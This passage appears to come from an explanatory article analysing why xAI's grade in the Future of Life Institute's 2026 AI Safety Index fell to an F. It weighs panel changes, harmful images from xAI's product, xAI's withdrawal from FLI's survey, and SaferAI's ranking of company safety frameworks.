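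The change in the panel matters less. Robert Trager of Oxford was the only one of the seven panellists who had joined since December 2025. If he graded xAI a full letter lower than the others did in every domain, he would have lowered its score by only about 0.14 with seven graders per domain, or 0.25 with four. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check this or work out the effect of members who left. The panel may have become stricter in general, since OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also got lower overall grades than in December, but Meta's grade rose and three other companies' grades stayed the same.

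The published data cannot show whether the images or the missing survey turned xAI's D into an F, because either could have taken the last 0.05 off its score. The images show serious harm from xAI's product. The missing survey shows only that xAI became less open with FLI, which is a fair reason for a lower grade in information sharing but doesn't show whether its safety work got worse.

### Other ratings and later events

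In 2025, SaferAI ranked xAI's draft last of five published safety frameworks, and in 2026 FLI's panel also placed xAI last of the five companies that had one. The panel set the grades itself, but FLI takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Axios carried no reply from xAI, though it did carry one from Mistral, which objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and took the companies' growing participation as a sign "that they care". By that standard, xAI's withdrawal is a bad sign, though xAI may have decided that the survey wasn't worth the effort. On 17 November 2026, FLI still listed the July edition as its latest, so xAI's current grade was still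 an F.
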